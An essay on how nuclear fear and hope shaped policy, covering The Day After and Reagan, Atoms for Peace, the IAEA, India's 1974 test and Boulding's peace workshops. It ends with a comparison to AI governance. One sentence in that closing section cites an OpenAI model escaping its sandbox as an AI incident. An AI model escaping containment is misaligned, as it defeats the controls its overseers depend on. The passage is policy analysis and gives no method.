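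Some campaigners had worried that the film would only cause despair. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, cites a study of American high school students from 1975 to 1984, which found that those who often worried about nuclear war took more interest in politics, while those who thought humanity was probably doomed took less. But the polls Powell collected give no sign that the film spread despair. On average, 40% of Americans thought a nuclear war likely or inevitable in 1982, 39% in 1983 and 23% by 1991. These averages combine questions with different wordings and time spans, so the small drop in 1983 means little.

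The first remedy viewers heard was the government's. The film's closing text expressed the hope that nations would "find means to avert the fateful day", but didn't name any. One anti-nuclear group wanted to advertise a phone number that people could call for advice on preventing war, but the ABC network refused to run the advertisement during the film or for 48 hours afterwards. Straight after the film, ABC interviewed the secretary of state, George Shultz, who said that America kept nuclear weapons only to make sure nobody used them. This may be why the film ended up helping Reagan, even though conservatives had called it propaganda for the freeze.

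### What Reagan took from it

Reagan had watched a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October. In his *Diary Entry* for that day, Reagan (1983) called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war. The freeze campaigners shared his fear but drew nearly the opposite conclusion.

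American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on such weapons. Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

Some historians think the film *The Day After* influenced Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union. Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan had begun to soften his language and move towards negotiation by January 1984, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* summarises her case that Reagan had become afraid of a confrontation getting out of control. Fischer includes the film among the causes, along with the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner. David Craig makes a stronger claim in *Apocalypse Television*, whose subtitle credits the film with helping to end the Cold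 War. Other historians think Reagan remained a hardliner and simply accepted the concessions Gorbachev offered.

The film is hard to separate from the other events of that autumn. In early November, Soviet forces nearly mistook a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for the start of a nuclear attack. Reagan's *Diary Entry* for 18 November, two days before the broadcast, covers the day the defence secretary and the country's top general briefed him on America's plans for nuclear war.

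Before he saw the film, Reagan had already offered in 1981 to give up the new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, and had said in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two countries agreed to much the same thing as his 1981 offer. Each side let the other's inspectors visit its missile bases, and together they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The film probably strengthened a fear that Reagan already had, but the treaty also needed a Soviet leader willing to accept it.

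### Eisenhower looks for some hope

In 1953, thirty years before the film, President Eisenhower's advisers were drafting a speech to tell Americans frankly how dangerous the nuclear arms race had become. The drafts were so full of mutual destruction that staff nicknamed them the "Bang! Bang!" papers. Eisenhower decided that fear was not enough and asked for something more hopeful.

The result was "Atoms for Peace", a speech he gave to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He began with the danger, including hydrogen bombs as powerful as millions of tons of TNT. Then he proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other bomb material to a new international agency. The agency would guard it and supply it for medicine, agriculture and electricity in countries short of power.

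Eisenhower's picture of the future lacked detail, but his plan specified how to keep nuclear material out of bombs. The superpowers would give it to the agency, starting with small amounts, and would not first have to agree on inspecting each other's arsenals. An American plan for international control of atomic energy had failed in 1946, partly over inspection and enforcement. Eisenhower also noted in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

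Soviet officials could see this too, and they had another objection. In 1954 Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov warned US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that power reactors produce plutonium, so spreading reactors would spread the means to make bombs.

During the negotiations, the plan became less about disarmament and more about inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and make sure nobody used its help for military purposes. A country that wanted a reactor or fuel through the agency had to keep records of its nuclear material, admit inspectors and let the agency review the reactor's design. India objected that this put poor countries under inspection while the nuclear powers went on making bombs. The countries that joined accepted inspection partly because they wanted the technology.

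The superpowers never handed over enough material to affect their arsenals. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The historian Kenneth Osgood treats the speech largely as Cold War propaganda that made the government look peaceful and the public less anxious about nuclear weapons while the government built more of them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, strengthened the bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return they kept the right to civilian technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Sharing the benefits therefore worked mostly on countries outside the race, and some writers now expect sharing AI to work in much the same way.

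### The bomb that came out of a research reactor

Molotov's warning proved right in India. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with the CIRUS research reactor, and the United States sold it the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier required IAEA inspections. Indian engineers extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel with a chemical process that the United States had declassified. In 1974 they used the plutonium in a nuclear test, which the Indian government said was consistent with its promise because it was a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

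Much of the help had bypassed the IAEA. The United States signed dozens of agreements directly with other countries, trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors, some of which ran on uranium enriched enough for a bomb. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, scientists from both sides of the Cold War published methods that governments had kept secret, including ways to separate plutonium. The agency had no general inspection system until 1961, and at first that system covered only small reactors.

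Inspection also has physical limits. The IAEA assumes that a country could make a bomb from about 8 kg of plutonium. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel might handle 8,000 kg a year. If inspectors could measure the flow only to within 1%, they could be off by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. They therefore also rely on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

Experts disagree about whether Atoms for Peace did more good than harm. Leonard Weiss, who helped write American non-proliferation law, argued in 2003 that it had sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they later faced a military threat. But Peter Lavoy credited the programme in 2003 with laying the foundations of the system that now restrains the spread of nuclear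 weapons, though he accepted that some countries had misused the help.

Nicholas Miller concluded in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes had rarely gone on to build bombs, partly because such programmes make a country easier to watch and give it more to lose from sanctions. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up work that could have led to a bomb, partly by threatening their civilian nuclear programmes. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American promises to defend allies probably account for part of the difference, so Atoms for Peace can't be the whole explanation.

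Eisenhower's speech wasn't solely to blame either. Britain, France, Canada and the Soviet Union also had nuclear technology to offer, and much of it would have spread without the speech. The clearest mistake was supplying the technology before the means of checking its use were ready. Once India had the reactor and the skills to use it, its suppliers could only refuse further help.

### Practising for a world without weapons

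Eisenhower's offer didn't describe a world without nuclear weapons, and the people campaigning for one couldn't describe it either. The sociologist and peace activist Elise Boulding complained about this in *A Disarmed World* (1977). She wrote that economists at a week-long seminar in Denmark in 1963, called "Images of a Disarmed World", produced plenty of analysis but "not one word about what the future would look like". Others had shown that disarmament need not wreck the economy and would free money for better uses, but this was again a list of benefits rather than a description of a disarmed world.

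Professional forecasters did no better, because they mostly extended past trends, and disarmament wasn't one of them. Boulding thought the difficulty went well beyond the peace movement: "few persons can imagine anything between the present way of life and catastrophe."

In the late 1970s Boulding and a colleague, Warren Ziegler, designed a workshop to practise this kind of imagining. Boulding (2002), in *A Journey into the Future*, describes the steps:

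1. Participants list what they hope to find in a peaceful world 30 years ahead.
2. They imagine visiting that world, explore how things work there and draw what they find.
3. In small groups, they work out which economic, political and social institutions keep it peaceful, and act out a scene from it.
4. Still imagining themselves in the future, they "remember" how it came about, working backwards to the present.
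5. Each person commits to doing something now to help bring it about.

The fourth step requires a theory of transition, which most hopeful pictures of AI lack. The Future of Life Institute's course in backcasting uses much the same method.

Boulding gives a full example from a Massachusetts prison, where she shortened the period to ten years. The prisoners drew countryside, sunlight and friendly people, and hardly any cars. In their history of the future, a new Earth Survival Organization replaces the United Nations in 2002, the Pentagon implodes, and power struggles stop attracting followers. They gave dates for these events but few causes. When they chose their own next steps, they most often mentioned inner peace and personal development.

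Boulding reports that diplomats, soldiers, church groups and activists drew similar worlds, all bright, clean and green. This is some evidence against the view that people agree only on what they fear. But such drawings don't show who owns the land or what happens when a country secretly rearms. The participants had also come to a workshop about peace, so they may not be typical.

The theory behind the workshops came from Fred Polak, a Dutch sociologist who believed that hopeful images of the future had drawn past civilisations towards them. Boulding's *Why Imagine The Future?* argues that such images lead people to form intentions and then act on them in their daily choices. This is hard to confirm from history, since a society may be hopeful because it is already doing well. Boulding also noticed that many past visions of the future were dreams of conquest.

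Boulding says the workshops "actually empowered people in their peace activism", but offers no measurements to support this. *Image and action in peace building* (Boulding, 1988) describes three very different groups that all managed to create positive images. Boulding also examines how the intensity of the experience related to participants' readiness to act, and asks what research might make the workshops more effective. Nobody seems to have compared participants with similar people who didn't attend, or counted what either group did in later years. No treaty can be traced to the workshops, though that would be a lot to expect.

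Vaughan (2025) argues in *A hard story to tell* that a world without nuclear weapons remains hard to imagine, especially for scholars of international relations, while nuclear deterrence threatens to end the world at any moment.

### Where AI is different

Nuclear fear and nuclear hope both had more effect on policy when someone tied them to a specific demand. The 1987 treaty specified which missiles to destroy and let inspectors watch. The IAEA could offer a reactor in exchange for access. Neither method applies straightforwardly to AI.

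By 1953 nobody had to imagine what an atomic bomb would do to a city, because two cities had been bombed. Politicians could disagree about Soviet intentions, but not about whether the bomb worked. No AI has caused a catastrophe, and incidents such as the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox are still far from one. A government can therefore deny the danger as well as reject the remedy. A frightening film about AI would have to convince viewers that the danger is real, whereas viewers of *The Day After* already knew that nuclear weapons could destroy cities.

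Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, which are hard to produce and give off radiation. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which only a few companies can make. But a trained model is a file that someone can copy, and better methods let developers do more with the same chips. If the computing power needed to build a dangerous system halved every year, a limit on computing power that was safe today would be 32 times too high in five years.

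Civilian and military uses are also easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while bombs usually need about 90%, so a country can have nuclear power without a weapon. The separation is only partial, since the same centrifuges can produce both. In AI, the skills that help a model find a drug or repair software may also help it design a pathogen or break into a network. A limit strict enough to prevent these harms may also rule out some of the cures people hope to get from AI.

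AI is in one way easier to share safely than nuclear technology. Canada couldn't take back India's reactor, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. This works only while the customer has no copy of the model and no good alternative.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States and later matched it as a nuclear power. Being behind was frightening but temporary, and by the time the superpowers negotiated limits, each could destroy the other. Governments that expect the first superintelligence to decide the contest permanently have less reason to wait for a similar balance.
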